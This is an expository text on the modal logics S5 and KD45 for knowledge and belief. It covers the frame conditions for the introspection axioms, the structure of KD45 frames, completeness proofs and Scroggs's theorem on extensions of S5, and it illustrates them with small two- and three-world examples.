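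## Introspection and the shapes of S5 and KD45 frames

S5 has factivity where KD45 has only consistency, but both have the same axioms for what agents know or believe about their own attitudes. Under positive introspection, or axiom 4, an agent who knows p knows that it knows p (Kp → KKp). Under negative introspection, or axiom 5, an agent who does not know p knows that it does not (not-Kp → K not-Kp). The versions for belief replace K with B. Philosophers dispute both axioms for knowledge, especially 5. On frames, axiom 4 corresponds to transitivity and axiom 5 to the Euclidean property, and together these conditions sort the worlds into groups.

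The proofs are easier to follow with a drawing in which each world is a dot, with an arrow to every world it leaves open. A world that leaves itself open has a loop.

### Axiom 4 and transitive frames

A relation is transitive if, whenever w leaves v open and v leaves u open, w also leaves u open. In the drawing, whenever one arrow goes from w to v and another from v to u, there is also an arrow directly from w to u.

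Suppose R is transitive and Kp is true at w. Take any v in R(w) and any u in R(v). By transitivity, u is in R(w), so p is true at u. This holds for every u in R(v), so Kp is true at v. Since v was any world in R(w), KKp is true at w.

Conversely, suppose that 4 is valid on a frame where w → v → u. Let p be true at exactly the worlds in R(w). Then Kp is true at w, so by axiom 4 KKp is too. Therefore Kp is true at v, and p is true at u. Since p is true only at worlds in R(w), it follows that w → u.

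If the open worlds are those whose temperature feels the same as the actual one, the evidence relation is not transitive for the person who cannot feel differences of less than one degree. At 20.0 degrees, every open temperature is below 21, so the person knows that the temperature is below 21. But 20.6 is open, and at 20.6 the person would not know this, because 21.2 would be open. So at 20.0 the person knows that the temperature is below 21 without knowing that they know it.

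### Axiom 5 and Euclidean frames

A relation is Euclidean if any two worlds left open from the same world leave each other open. In the drawing, if arrows go from w to v and from w to u, then arrows also go from v to u and from u to v. Since v and u may be the same world, every world with an arrow coming in also has an arrow to itself.

Suppose the agent does not know p at w. Then p is false at some world u in R(w). If R is Euclidean, u is also in R(v) for every v in R(w), so Kp is false at every such v and K¬Kp is true at w.

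For the converse, suppose that 5 is valid on a frame where w leaves open both v and u. Let p be true everywhere except at u. The agent does not know p at w, so by axiom 5 it knows at w that it does not know p. Kp is therefore false at v, so v leaves open some world where p is false. The only such world is u, so v leaves u open.

Hal's relation fails this condition at t, because t leaves both h and t open but h does not leave t open. *Completeness and Complexity* describes a less artificial case. Fred's wife Harriet told him she was visiting her friend Alice, but he has forgotten. He considers it possible that she said she was visiting her brother Bob. But she and Bob had a fight the week before, so Fred would have remembered if she had said "Bob". The world where she said "Alice" leaves open the world where she said "Bob", but not the other way round. If each world also leaves itself open,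 Fred's relation is the same as Hal's. He does not know that Harriet said "Bob", and he does not know that he doesn't know it.

As the chapter notes, Fred might infer by introspection that she did not say "Bob", because he would have remembered it if she had. He would then be using his own ignorance as evidence. An agent that satisfies axiom 5 has already drawn every such conclusion, so it never considers possible a world where it knows more than it actually does.

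### Why T and 5 are enough for S5

Reflexivity and the Euclidean property together give symmetry and transitivity, so they make R an equivalence relation, as S5 requires.

1. For symmetry, suppose w → v. By reflexivity w → w, so two arrows fork from w, one to v and one to w itself. By the Euclidean property, v → w.
2. For transitivity, suppose w → v and v → u. By symmetry v → w, so two arrows fork from v, one to w and one to u. By the Euclidean property, w → u.

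Conversely, every equivalence relation is Euclidean. If w → v and w → u, then v → w by symmetry, and v → u by transitivity. A frame therefore validates both T and 5 exactly when its relation is an equivalence relation.

Symmetry also has its own axiom, B, which is p → KMp. It means that if p is true, the agent knows that p is compatible with what it knows. If R is symmetric and p is true at w, then w is in R(v) for every v in R(w), so Mp is true at every such v and KMp is true at w. Conversely, suppose B is valid and p is true only at w. Then for every v in R(w), R(v) must contain a world where p is true. That world can only be w, so R is symmetric.

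The argument about arrows has a counterpart in the axioms, which *Completeness and Complexity* sets as an exercise. By T, if p is true then the agent does not know not-p, so p → Mp. Axiom 5 applied to not-p is Mp → KMp. Together these give B, p → KMp. Substituting Kp for p in B gives Kp → KMKp. Axiom 5 also gives MKp → Kp, because an agent that did not know p would know that it didn't, and knowing p would then be incompatible with what it knows. The agent knows this logical truth too, so KMKp → KKp. Combined with Kp → KMKp, this gives Kp → KKp, which is axiom 4, so axiom 4 is redundant in S5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that authors often list it anyway because it expresses an important principle about knowledge.

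If we replace T with D, the argument fails at its first step, which needs a loop at w that seriality does not guarantee. Lena's frame is serial, transitive and Euclidean, but it has an arrow from t to h and none back.

Axiom 4 is also no longer redundant in KD45. Suppose there are three worlds, where v and u each leave open both v and u, and w leaves open only v. This relation is serial and Euclidean but not transitive, because w → v and v → u but not w → u. Let p be true only at v. The agent believes p at w but not at v, so at w it believes that it does not believe p. Axiom 4 rules this out, but axiom 5 does not, because axiom 5 applies only when the agent lacks a belief.

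Logicians name these systems by adding letters to K, the logic of all frames. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, KT5, KT45, KTB4, KDB4 and KDB5 are all equivalent to S5. The last two do not list T as an axiom, but their other axioms imply it. Seriality gives w → v for some v, and symmetry gives v → w. Either transitivity or the Euclidean property then gives w → w. So adding B to KD45 has the same effect as adding T. Both axioms fail for Lena at t, where the coin shows tails but she believes that tails is incompatible with her beliefs.

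### What every KD45 frame looks like

Every KD45 frame can be built from an equivalence relation E, which divides the worlds into cells, and a set S that contains at least one world from each cell. The worlds accessible from w are those in both w's cell and S. In symbols, R(w) = E(w) ∩ S.

A relation R between worlds is serial, transitive and Euclidean if and only if it can be defined from an equivalence relation E and a set S that contains at least one world from each equivalence class of E. Under this definition, R relates w to v exactly when E relates w to v and v is in S.

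Every relation built in this way is serial, transitive and Euclidean. R is serial because every cell has a member in S. If w leaves v open, then w and v are in the same cell, so both leave open exactly the members of S in that cell, and R(v) = R(w). R is therefore transitive, since any world open from v is open from w, and Euclidean, since any world open from w is open from v.

For the other direction, suppose that R is serial, transitive and Euclidean. The main step is to show that if w leaves v open, then R(v) = R(w). By transitivity, every world open from v is open from w, and by the Euclidean property, every world open from w is open from v. Let E link w and v exactly when R(w) = R(v), which makes E an equivalence relation, and let S be the set of worlds that leave themselves open. Three things remain to be checked.

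1. If w leaves v open, then E links w to v and v is in S. We have just shown that R(v) = R(w), so E links them. Since v is in R(w), it is also in R(v), so v leaves itself open.
2. If E links w to v and v is in S, then w leaves v open. Since v is in S, it is in R(v), which is the same set as R(w).
3. Every cell has a member in S. By seriality, each w leaves some v open, and by the first point v is in S and in the same cell as w.

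R also determines E and S uniquely. A world leaves itself open exactly when it is in S, so S must be the set of worlds that leave themselves open. Two worlds are in the same cell of E exactly when they leave open the same worlds, because each world leaves open the members of S in its own cell, and there is always at least one. *Hypergraph Semantics for Doxastic Logics* describes E as the smallest equivalence relation that contains R. Two worlds are in the same cell exactly when we can get from one to the other by following arrows forwards or backwards, and two moves are always enough, first forwards to a world in S and then backwards.

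Lena's frame has one cell, {h, t}, and S is {h}. For Nils and Vera, S contains both worlds. Hal's relation cannot be built this way. His two worlds leave open different sets of worlds, so they would have to be in different cells. But t leaves h open, so they would also have to be in the same cell.

S5 is the special case where S contains every world, so R(w) is the whole cell E(w) and R is the same relation as E. Conversely, if R is an equivalence relation, every world w is in R(w) and therefore in S. A KD45 frame also has cells, but its belief worlds, which are the worlds in S, may make up only part of each cell.

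Zoe's yard is an example with two cells, one where she hears clucking and one where she hears silence. Suppose she assumes there is no dog, whatever she hears. S then contains the world without a dog from each cell. When there is a hen and a dog, Zoe rightly believes there is a hen and wrongly believes there is no dog. She also correctly believes that she has both beliefs. Each cell has two worlds and so three non-empty subsets, which gives nine possible relations for Zoe's beliefs with the same cells. Only one is an S5 relation, the one on which she has no opinion about the dog in either cell.

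We defined the cells here from the agent's beliefs, not its evidence. They match the cells of the same-evidence relation if agents with the same evidence have the same beliefs and an agent is never wrong about which evidence it has. If Zoe could hear clucking and believe that she was hearing silence, her beliefs would leave open the same worlds in both cases, and the construction would put clucking worlds and silent worlds in one cell despite the different evidence.

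### What each condition contributes

The Euclidean property alone produces much of this structure. *Modal logics of almost sure validities* (2024) proves that every Euclidean frame has a unique set U of worlds such that all arrows end in U and the relation is an equivalence relation within U. U consists of the worlds with at least one incoming arrow. It divides into clusters, and each world has an arrow to every world in its cluster, including itself.

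A world outside U can have arrows to only one cluster, since any two worlds it has arrows to must have arrows to each other. In a Euclidean frame, it may have arrows to all, some or none of the worlds in that cluster. Seriality requires at least one arrow, and transitivity then requires arrows to the whole cluster. An outside world can therefore link to a cluster of m worlds in 2ᵐ − 1 ways in a serial Euclidean frame, but in only one way in a KD45 frame. In the three-world example above, the cluster is {v, u}, and w has an arrow to only one of those two worlds.

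*True Lies* (2016) uses this structure to simplify drawings of KD45 models. Each world outside the clusters, which the paper calls an "unreachable state", points to exactly one cluster. The drawings can leave out many arrows, including the loops, because any world with an incoming arrow must be in a cluster. Beliefs can be false only at unreachable states. At a world in a cluster, the agent considers that world possible, so everything the agent believes there is true.

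With a single agent, the truth of a sentence at w depends only on w and the worlds we can reach from it by following arrows, which in a KD45 frame are just the worlds in R(w). *Completeness and Complexity* concludes that a KD45 model needs only one "real" world and a non-empty set of worlds that the agent considers possible, which may or may not include the real one. For S5 we need only a set of worlds with an arrow from every world to every world, so we can drop R and read K as "true in every world of the model".

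An agent has the same beliefs at every world it leaves open, so repeating the operator adds nothing. In KD45, BBp is equivalent to Bp, and B not-Bp is equivalent to not-Bp. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues report that every sentence of single-agent S5 is equivalent to one in which no K appears inside another. They also report that, for one agent, deciding whether a sentence is true at some world of some S5 or KD45 model is exactly as hard as the corresponding problem for propositional logic. Small models are enough because the frames have a simple shape. A model that makes a sentence true at w needs only w, one open world to keep the relation serial, and, for each false part of the form Bq, an open world where q is false.

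With two or more agents, the problem moves to the class PSPACE, which computer scientists generally believe is harder. Each agent's own relation still has the structure described above, but one agent's cells can overlap another's. We then have to consider what the first agent believes about the second agent's beliefs about the first, and this nesting can continue without reducing to a simpler form.

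### Believing that one's beliefs are true

A KD45 agent can have false beliefs, but for each p, it believes that if it believes p, then p is true. That is, B(Bp → p) is valid on every KD45 frame. Let w be any world and v any world in R(w). By the structure result, v is in S, so v is in R(v). If the agent believes p at v, then p is true throughout R(v), including at v. So Bp → p is true at v. Since v was any world in R(w), the agent believes Bp → p at w.

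We can also derive the principle from axiom 5 by considering two cases. If the agent believes p, it also believes "if I believe p, then p", which follows from p. If it does not believe p, then by axiom 5 it believes that it does not, so it also believes the conditional, which follows from that.

The derivation uses neither D nor 4, so B(Bp → p) is weaker than the full KD45 system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* pairs it with "shift reflexive" frames, where every world with an incoming arrow has a loop. The formula is valid only on such frames. Suppose an arrow runs from w to v, and let p be true at exactly the worlds in R(v). The agent then believes p at v. If B(Bp → p) is valid, it is true at w, so Bp → p is true at v. Therefore p is true at v, which means v is in R(v) and has a loop.

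Believing that a belief is true does not make it true. At t, Lena believes that the coin shows heads, and she also believes that if she believes it shows heads, then it does. This conditional is false at t, but she believes it because it is true at h, the only world she leaves open.

The result extends to the whole of S5. Replacing K with B throughout any theorem of S5 gives a sentence that a KD45 agent believes at every world, because the worlds the agent leaves open form a cluster, within which the relation is an equivalence relation. Only theorems of S5 have this property. Any other sentence is false at some world of some S5 model. That model is also a KD45 model, and an agent in that world leaves that world open, so the agent does not believe the sentence.

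A KD45 believer therefore believes that its beliefs have the properties that S5 assigns to knowledge, including factivity. This fits Fred, who would say he "knows" that his son does not take drugs. It fits less well with people who expect some of their beliefs to be mistaken, so B(Bp → p) is a controversial standard for rational belief.

### Soundness and completeness

So far we have matched axioms with frames. Both logics are also complete, which means that every sentence valid on all equivalence frames is provable in S5, and every sentence valid on all serial, transitive and Euclidean frames is provable in KD45. The match alone does not guarantee this, because it leaves open whether some further law holds on every equivalence frame but has no proof from T and 5.

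In both systems, a proof may use any propositional tautology, any instance of the system's own axioms, and any instance of the distribution axiom, K(p → q) → (Kp → Kq). It may also use modus ponens, which allows q to be inferred from p and p → q, and necessitation, which allows Kp to be inferred once p has been proved. In KD45, B replaces K. Soundness, the converse of completeness, is easier to prove, since the axioms are valid on the system's frames and the rules preserve validity.

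Completeness requires a counterexample for every sentence that has no proof. The usual method is to construct one large model, the canonical model, that contains all the counterexamples. Several logicians, among them David Makinson and David Kaplan, seem to have worked out this method independently in the 1960s. The method has four steps.

1. **Worlds.** A set of sentences is consistent if the system cannot refute any finite part of it. It is maximal if adding any other sentence would make it inconsistent. Each maximal consistent set contains exactly one of p and not-p for every sentence p, so it is like a complete description of a world. These sets are the worlds of the canonical model. To extend any consistent set to a maximal one, we go through all the sentences in order and add each one that preserves consistency.
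2. **Relation and valuation.** A world Γ leaves a world Δ open when Δ contains every sentence p for which Γ contains Kp. An atomic sentence is true at Γ when Γ contains it.
3. **Truth lemma.** Every sentence, however complex, is true at exactly the worlds that contain it. The hard case is a sentence Kq that Γ does not contain, since we then need an open world where q is false. Collect every p for which Kp is in Γ, and add not-q. If this collection were inconsistent, finitely many of the sentences p would together imply q. By the second rule and the distribution axiom, the corresponding sentences Kp would imply Kq, and Γ would contain Kq after all. The collection is therefore consistent, and we can extend it to the world we need.
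4. **Counterexample.** If a sentence has no proof, its negation is consistent and so belongs to some maximal consistent set. By the truth lemma, the unprovable sentence is false at that world.

This proves completeness for K, the logic of all frames. For S5 and KD45, we also need the canonical relation to have the right properties. According to the Open Logic Project's *Frame Completeness*, a logic that contains D, T, B, 4 or 5 has a canonical model that is serial, reflexive, symmetric, transitive or Euclidean respectively. For T, if Γ contains Kp, it also contains p, so Γ leaves itself open. For 5, suppose that Γ leaves both Δ and Θ open and that Δ contains Kp. If Γ did not contain Kp, it would contain not-Kp, and by axiom 5 also K not-Kp. Δ would then contain both Kp and not-Kp, which is impossible because Δ is consistent. Γ therefore contains Kp, so Θ contains p. This holds for every such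 p, so Δ leaves Θ open.

In the 1995 textbook chapter, a model could make every instance of T true without being reflexive. The canonical model must be reflexive if it makes every instance of T true, because its relation includes every arrow that the sentences permit.

Edward Lemmon and Dana Scott found that all five axioms fit one general pattern, as explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The pattern is MʰKⁱp → KʲMᵏp, where each raised letter is the number of times its operator appears in a row. The matching condition on frames is that whenever h steps lead from w to v and j steps lead from w to u, some world is reachable both from v in i steps and from u in k steps. Taking zero steps means staying at the same world.

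| Axiom | h, i, j, k | Condition on the relation |
|---|---|---|
| T: Kp → p | 0, 1, 0, 0 | w → w |
| D: Kp → Mp | 0, 1, 0, 1 | w → x for some x |
| B: p → KMp | 0, 0, 1, 1 | if w → u, then u → w |
| 4: Kp → KKp | 0, 1, 2, 0 | if w → x → u, then w → u |
| 5: Mp → KMp | 1, 0, 1, 1 | if w → v and w → u, then u → v |

Lemmon and Scott proved that adding any set of axioms of this form to K gives a logic that is sound and complete for the frames meeting the matching conditions. This theorem therefore establishes completeness for both S5 and KD45. It also gives another proof that the five axiom sets for S5 are equivalent, since all five correspond to the frames whose relation is an equivalence relation.

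## All sixteen relations on two worlds

With only two worlds, we can list every possible evidence relation and see which ones each axiom excludes. R(h) and R(t) can each be any of four sets: ∅ (the empty set), {h}, {t} or {h, t}. This gives 4 × 4 = 16 relations. Each row of the table fixes R(h) and each column fixes R(t).

| | R(t) = ∅ | R(t) = {h} | R(t) = {t} | R(t) = {h, t} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
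| R(h) = ∅ | not serial | not serial | not serial | not serial |
| R(h) = {h} | not serial (Dora) | KD45 (Lena) | S5 and KD45 (Vera) | reflexive, not Euclidean (Hal) |
| R(h) = {t} | not serial | serial, not transitive | KD45 (Lena reversed) | serial, not transitive |
| R(h) = {h, t} | not serial | serial, not transitive | reflexive, not Euclidean (Hal reversed) | S5 and KD45 (Nils) |

In the seven relations along the top and left edges, at least one world has no accessible worlds, so the agent believes every proposition at that world, as Dora does at t. The other nine relations are serial.

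Four of the nine are reflexive: those of Vera, Nils, Hal and Hal reversed. All four are transitive, because a reflexive relation can fail to be transitive only if there are at least three worlds, as in the earlier temperature example. So on two worlds, an agent whose knowledge is factive always knows that it knows something when it does. It can still fail to know that it doesn't know something, as Hal does at t. If we also require negative introspection, only the identity and universal relations remain, which are the only equivalence relations on two worlds.

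For KD45, we choose the cells and then the belief worlds in each cell. If h and t are in separate cells, each must be a belief world, which gives the identity relation. If they share a cell, the belief worlds can be h alone, t alone, or both, which gives "both worlds to h", "both worlds to t", and the universal relation, respectively. That makes four KD45 relations.

The three remaining serial relations belong to agents whose beliefs about the coin are consistent but who are wrong about their own beliefs. Suppose that at each world the agent leaves open only the other. At h the agent believes that the coin shows tails, but it also believes that it believes heads, because that is what it believes at t, the only world it leaves open. If instead R(h) is {t} and R(t) is {h, t}, the agent at h believes tails but believes that it has no opinion. The third relation is the second with h and t exchanged.

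Two worlds are too few to distinguish some neighbouring logics. *Extensions of K5* (2023) starts from K5, the logic of Euclidean frames, and adds every combination of the axioms 4, D, B and T. The sixteen combinations give only six different logics: K5, KD5, K45, KD45, KB5 and S5. Seven relations on two worlds are Euclidean, and all seven are transitive, so K5 and K45 have the same two-world frames, as do KD5 and KD45. This is why the earlier example of a serial Euclidean relation that violates axiom 4 needed three worlds.

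### Four agents and four propositions

The next table shows where each of the four original agents knows or believes each proposition.

| Proposition | Vera knows it at | Nils knows it at | Lena believes it at | Hal knows it at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ (a contradiction) | neither world | neither world | neither world | neither world |
| {h} (heads) | h | neither world | both worlds | h |
| {t} (tails) | t | neither world | neither world | neither world |
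| {h, t} (a tautology) | both worlds | both worlds | both worlds | both worlds |

Each entry describes a set of worlds, so it is one of the four propositions, and we can look it up again in the same column. For example, Lena believes "heads" at both worlds, so the proposition that she believes it is {h, t}. The last row shows that she believes that proposition at both worlds too.

We can check the axioms by reading down a column. Factivity holds if every entry lies within the proposition at the left of its row. Consistency holds if no world appears in the entries for both "heads" and "tails". Positive introspection holds if, when we look up each entry as a proposition in the same column, the result includes every world in that entry. Negative introspection holds if the set of worlds missing from each entry passes the same test.

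The entries in the two middle rows determine the rest of the column, because an agent believes a tautology everywhere and believes a contradiction exactly where it believes both "heads" and "tails". Each of those two entries can be any of four sets, so there are sixteen possible columns, one for each relation.

Vera's column repeats the proposition at the left, so for her Kp and p are equivalent, and she knows every truth. She is the two-world case of Schwarz's omniscient agent, for whom only the actual world is open. Nils is the opposite case, because both worlds are open to him at each world. He knows nothing contingent, that is, nothing true in one world and false in the other. He does know about his ignorance, because "Nils does not know that the coin shows heads" is the proposition {h, t}, which is true in both worlds.

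The columns for the identity and universal frames pass every test for S5, and so every test for KD45. We could change "knows" to "believes" in their headings without changing any entries, and the columns would describe someone whose beliefs are all true. These two frames therefore do not show how knowledge differs from belief, but Lena's column does. Its entry for "heads" includes t, where the coin shows tails, so factivity fails, though the column passes the tests for consistency and both kinds of introspection. On two worlds, the only relations that are KD45 but not S5 are Lena's and the one we get by swapping the two worlds in hers.

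Hal's column fails only the test for negative introspection, because at t he does not know that he doesn't know "heads".

Hal's negative introspection fails only for falsehoods, however. The only truth he does not know at t is that the coin shows tails. He knows this at neither world, so "Hal does not know that it shows tails" is true at both, and he knows it. Hal's frame therefore validates a weaker form of negative introspection, which Schwarz calls 0.4: if p is true and the agent does not know p, the agent knows that it does not know p. Philosophers who reject S5 for knowledge often appeal to cases with Hal's structure, including the brain in a vat.

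### Why error with indecision needs a third world

On two worlds, a consistent agent with a false belief has an opinion about everything. If the agent believes something false at w, the belief is true throughout R(w) but false at w, so w is not in R(w). Since the relation is serial, R(w) is not empty, so it contains only the other world. The agent therefore believes exactly what is true at that world, which includes either p or not-p for every proposition p. This argument uses only seriality, so it applies to all nine serial relations.

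People are often wrong about one question and undecided about another. Suppose that in the earlier crime with three suspects, the witness lied and the gardener did it. The investigators falsely believe that the culprit is the butler or the cook, and they have no opinion about which. Modeling this takes three worlds, one for each culprit. Each world leaves open the butler and cook worlds but not the gardener world. The relation is KD45, with one cell and two belief worlds.

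Three worlds have 2⁹ = 512 possible relations, since each of the nine arrows may be present or absent, and 17 of these relations are KD45. To count them, we split the worlds into cells and choose a non-empty subset of each cell as its belief worlds. A cell of m worlds has 2ᵐ − 1 such subsets, so a single cell of three worlds gives seven relations. The three ways to split the worlds into a pair and a single world give three relations each, or nine in total. Three separate cells give one more.

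Five of the 17 are equivalence relations and allow no false beliefs. The other 12 allow false beliefs, but in only three of them can the agent be wrong and undecided at the same time. These three differ in which suspect the investigators might wrongly rule out. In the other nine, the agent considers only one world possible wherever it is wrong, as on two worlds.

### What each frame adds to the general laws

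Every theorem of S5 is valid on Vera's frame and on Nils's, because both relations are equivalence relations. Each frame also validates sentences that are not theorems of S5, so neither determines S5.

On Vera's frame, the additional law is p → Kp. Since Kp and p are equivalent there, we can delete every K from a sentence without changing its truth value, which leaves ordinary propositional logic.

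On Nils's frame p → Kp fails, but the following sentence is valid, where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and":

Kp ∨ K(p → q) ∨ K((p ∧ q) → r)

All three parts of the sentence are false at a world only if that world leaves open a world where p is false, one where p is true and q is false, and one where p and q are true and r is false. These must be three different worlds, so the sentence cannot fail on a frame with only two.

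It does fail for investigators who have not ruled out any of the three suspects. Let p be the proposition that the butler is innocent, q that the cook is innocent, and r that the gardener is innocent. The investigators do not know that the butler is innocent, since he may be the culprit. They do not know that if the butler is innocent then the cook is too, since the cook may have done it. They also do not know that if both are innocent then the gardener is too. Their relation is universal on three worlds, so the sentence is not a theorem of S5.

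The letter r is not essential. Replacing it with a contradiction gives the earlier example of a sentence valid on every two-world frame, that p with q, p without q, and not-p are never all compatible with what someone knows. With p and not-p exchanged, this is the second in a series of sentences that Gärdenfors (1973) used in *On the Extensions of S5* to measure the size of a universal frame. The nth sentence contains n letters and is valid on a universal frame exactly when the frame has at most n worlds.

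A sentence with only one letter is a theorem of S5 exactly when it is valid on Nils's frame. If two worlds in the same cell agree about p, we can merge them without affecting any sentence about p alone. This leaves at most two worlds in the cell, one where p is true and one where it is false. If only one remains, we can copy it. Every counterexample to a one-letter sentence on an equivalence frame therefore has a counterpart on Nils's frame. With k letters, 2ᵏ worlds are enough, a result Gärdenfors credits to W. T. Parry, who published it in 1933. Factivity, consistency and both introspection axioms each use only one letter, so the box with Nils beside it is a complete test for principles of this kind.

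For example, "the agent knows p or knows not-p" is not a theorem of S5, because Nils knows neither "heads" nor "tails". If we add it to S5 as a new law, we get Vera's logic. Suppose p is true. By factivity the agent does not know not-p, so by the new law it knows p, which gives p → Kp. Gärdenfors shows that adding any one-letter sentence that S5 does not prove results in either a contradiction or p → Kp.

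Adding the corresponding law for belief, "the agent believes p or believes not-p", to KD45 instead gives exactly the logic of Lena's frame. In the pattern that Lemmon and Scott found, h and j are 1 and i and k are 0, and the matching condition is that no world has arrows to two different worlds. Together with KD45, this means that each cell has exactly one belief world. Arrows from any world in the cell lead only to that belief world, so the part of the frame that matters looks like Lena's frame from t or, if we start at the belief world, from h. An agent can therefore have an opinion on every question, satisfy both introspection axioms and still be wrong, whereas an S5 agent with an answer to every question must have the right answers.

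### Scroggs's theorem

Let S5ₙ be the logic of the universal frame with n worlds. The first two logics in this infinite series are Vera's, S5₁, and Nils's, S5₂. Vera's is S5₁ because each of her worlds is a separate cell, and what is true at a world depends only on the worlds in its cell. Only the size of the largest cell affects a frame's logic. The four worlds of Zoe's yard form two cells of two, so her frame has the same logic as Nils's. Each player's relation in the three-card game also has this logic, because every cell contains two deals.

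Larger cells validate fewer sentences. If a sentence fails on a universal frame with n worlds, it also fails on one with n + 1, because we can duplicate one of the n worlds. S5₁ therefore contains S5₂, which contains S5₃, and so on, and all of them contain S5. Gärdenfors's sentences show that these logics are all different.

The consistent extensions of S5 are exactly S5 itself and the logics S5₁, S5₂, S5₃ and so on, where an extension is a set of sentences that includes all of S5's theorems and obeys the same rules. Scroggs (1951) proved this theorem in *Extensions of the Lewis system S5*. The statement here follows Bezhanishvili and Fernández-Duque (2021), *The Baire closure and its logic*.

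We can prove this using canonical models.

1. Let L be an extension of S5, and let A be a sentence that L does not prove. The canonical model for L makes every theorem of L true at every world and makes A false at some world. Its relation is an equivalence relation, since L contains T and 5. Keep only the cell of the world where A is false.
2. Consider only the letters that occur in A, and merge the worlds that agree on all of them. With k letters at most 2ᵏ worlds remain. Every sentence in these letters keeps its truth value, so A is still false somewhere.
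3. Any two of the remaining worlds now differ on some letter, so for every set of these worlds there is a sentence true at exactly its members. Changing the valuation therefore has the same effect as substituting other sentences for letters. L is closed under substitution, so all its theorems are valid on this finite universal frame, whatever the valuation.

Every sentence that is not a theorem of L therefore fails on some finite universal frame where all of L's theorems are valid, so those frames determine L. If L's theorems are valid on the universal frame with n worlds, they are also valid on all smaller ones. If there is a largest such n, L is S5ₙ. If the theorems are valid on universal frames of every finite size, L is S5. If they are valid on none of these frames, L proves every sentence and is inconsistent.

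Therefore, any law that strengthens S5 as a logic of a single agent's knowledge does so by limiting how many different possibilities the agent's evidence can leave open, whatever the law appears to be about. This makes S5 a natural stopping point, though it gives no reason to think that people's knowledge satisfies S5.

Scroggs stated the result in terms of truth tables, not worlds. An ordinary truth table has two values, true and false, but a table can also have four, such as the four propositions about the coin. Nils's column then shows how to calculate the value of Kp from the value of p: if p is a tautology, so is Kp, and otherwise Kp is a contradiction. According to Gärdenfors, C. I. Lewis and C. H. Langford printed this four-valued table in 1932, before anyone interpreted it in terms of worlds. The universal frame with n worlds gives a table with 2ⁿ values. Scroggs started from James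 Dugundji's result, published in 1940, that no finite table validates exactly the theorems of S5.

No finite frame determines S5. If a finite frame's largest cell has n worlds, the frame validates the nth of Gärdenfors's sentences, which S5 does not prove. A universal frame with infinitely many worlds does determine S5, at least for the usual language with countably many letters. Every sentence that S5 does not prove fails on some finite universal frame, and it still fails when we make that frame infinite by copying one of its worlds infinitely many times.

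The extensions of KD45 do not form a single chain, since neither S5 (with B in place of K) nor the logic of Lena's frame contains the other. Factivity fails for Lena, and "the agent believes p or believes not-p" fails for Nils. KD45 still has only countably many extensions. *Canonicity in power and modal logics of finite achronal width* (2022) cites this as an established result for the weaker logic K5, and every extension of KD45 also extends K5.

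### No law can exclude omniscience

Vera's logic is at the strong end of Scroggs's chain, so any consistent set of laws that includes S5 is true of her. In 1971 David Makinson proved more generally that every consistent logic that contains K (the logic of all frames) and is closed under K's rules is valid on at least one of the two single-world frames. In one, the world leaves itself open, as each of Vera's worlds does. In the other, nothing is open and the agent believes everything.

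The consistency axiom D excludes the frame where nothing is open, so every consistent logic containing D must be valid on the other one. For a direct proof, we assume that a sentence of the logic is false on that frame under some valuation. We replace each letter in the sentence with a tautology if the letter is true under the valuation, and with a contradiction if it is false. The resulting sentence has no letters and also belongs to the logic. The logic proves that the agent believes a tautology and, by D, that the agent does not believe a contradiction. We can therefore remove the belief operators one at a time, starting with the innermost, until the sentence reduces to a contradiction, which makes the logic inconsistent.

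So every theorem of a consistent logic that includes D is true of Vera. A philosopher may be certain that everyone is ignorant of something, but cannot express this by adding axioms for K. The logic can permit ignorance, by being valid on frames such as Nils's, but it cannot require it.

### Vera and Nils at the same box

So far each agent has been in a separate version of the story. Now suppose Vera and Nils are both at the box. Vera can see the coin, Nils can see her looking at it but cannot see it himself, and each is aware of the other's situation. The worlds are still h and t. We need two relations, the identity relation for Vera and the universal relation for Nils, and two operators, K_V and K_N.

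Vera knows "heads" exactly at h and "tails" exactly at t. To find out what Nils knows about this, we treat Vera's knowledge as a proposition and look it up in his column.

- "Vera knows that the coin shows heads" is {h}. Nils knows {h} at neither world, so he never knows that Vera knows it shows heads.
- "Vera knows that it shows heads or knows that it shows tails" is {h, t}. Nils knows {h, t} at both worlds, so he always knows that Vera knows which side is up.

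Nils therefore knows that Vera has the answer, but he does not know what it is. The entry for his ignorance in Vera's column shows that she knows he does not have the answer.

If Nils had known that Vera knew "heads", he would have known "heads" himself. Schwarz gives the general principle K₁K₂p → K₁p and points out that it needs no special axiom relating the agents. It follows from the factivity of the second agent's knowledge. If the second agent knows p at every world the first leaves open, then p is true at all of those worlds, so the first agent knows p.

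In this model the converse also holds for Nils. If he knows something, he also knows that Vera knows it, because she knows every truth. This depends on these particular relations and fails if we exchange the two agents, since at h Vera knows "heads" and Nils does not.

The principle also fails if we replace the second agent's knowledge with belief. Suppose Lena joins them and trusts the stuck lamp, and Nils knows it is stuck. Lena believes "heads" at both worlds, so Nils knows that she believes it. He can't conclude that the coin shows heads, because her belief is false at t. The proposition "Vera knows that the coin shows heads" is also {h}, so Lena believes it at both worlds too. At t she is therefore wrong about both the coin and Vera.

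However, two worlds are not enough to represent Nils being unsure whether Vera looked at the coin. If Vera's relation is an equivalence relation, she knows which side is up either at both worlds or at neither, so Nils always knows whether she knows. Representing his uncertainty requires four worlds, because the coin may show heads or tails and Vera may or may not have looked. Nils leaves all four open. At each world where she looked, Vera leaves open only that world. At each world where she did not look, she leaves open both worlds where she did not look. "Vera knows which side is up" is true at two of the four worlds, so Nils does not know whether it is true.

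### Learning as a change of relation

If Nils opens the box and looks, his relation changes from universal to identity. We remove both arrows between h and t, so {h, t} shrinks to {h} at h and to {t} at t. The model has to change at both worlds even if the coin shows heads, because it represents what Nils would see in either case.

If we removed only the arrow from h to t, we would get Hal's relation. Suppose a bell rings if the coin shows heads and stays silent if it shows tails, and Nils knows this. At h the bell rules out t, and at t the silence rules out h, so he has the identity relation. He would have Hal's relation only if he drew no conclusion from the silence.

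With more worlds, learning can happen in stages. Schwarz describes Ava, who has two face-down cards, each either red or black. At first, all four possible combinations are open from each other. When she turns over the first card, the arrows between worlds that differ in its colour disappear, leaving two cells of two worlds. When she turns over the second, each world has an arrow only to itself. In Scroggs's chain, the logic of her frame goes from S5₄ to S5₂ to S5₁, so more sentences become valid as her evidence leaves fewer worlds open.

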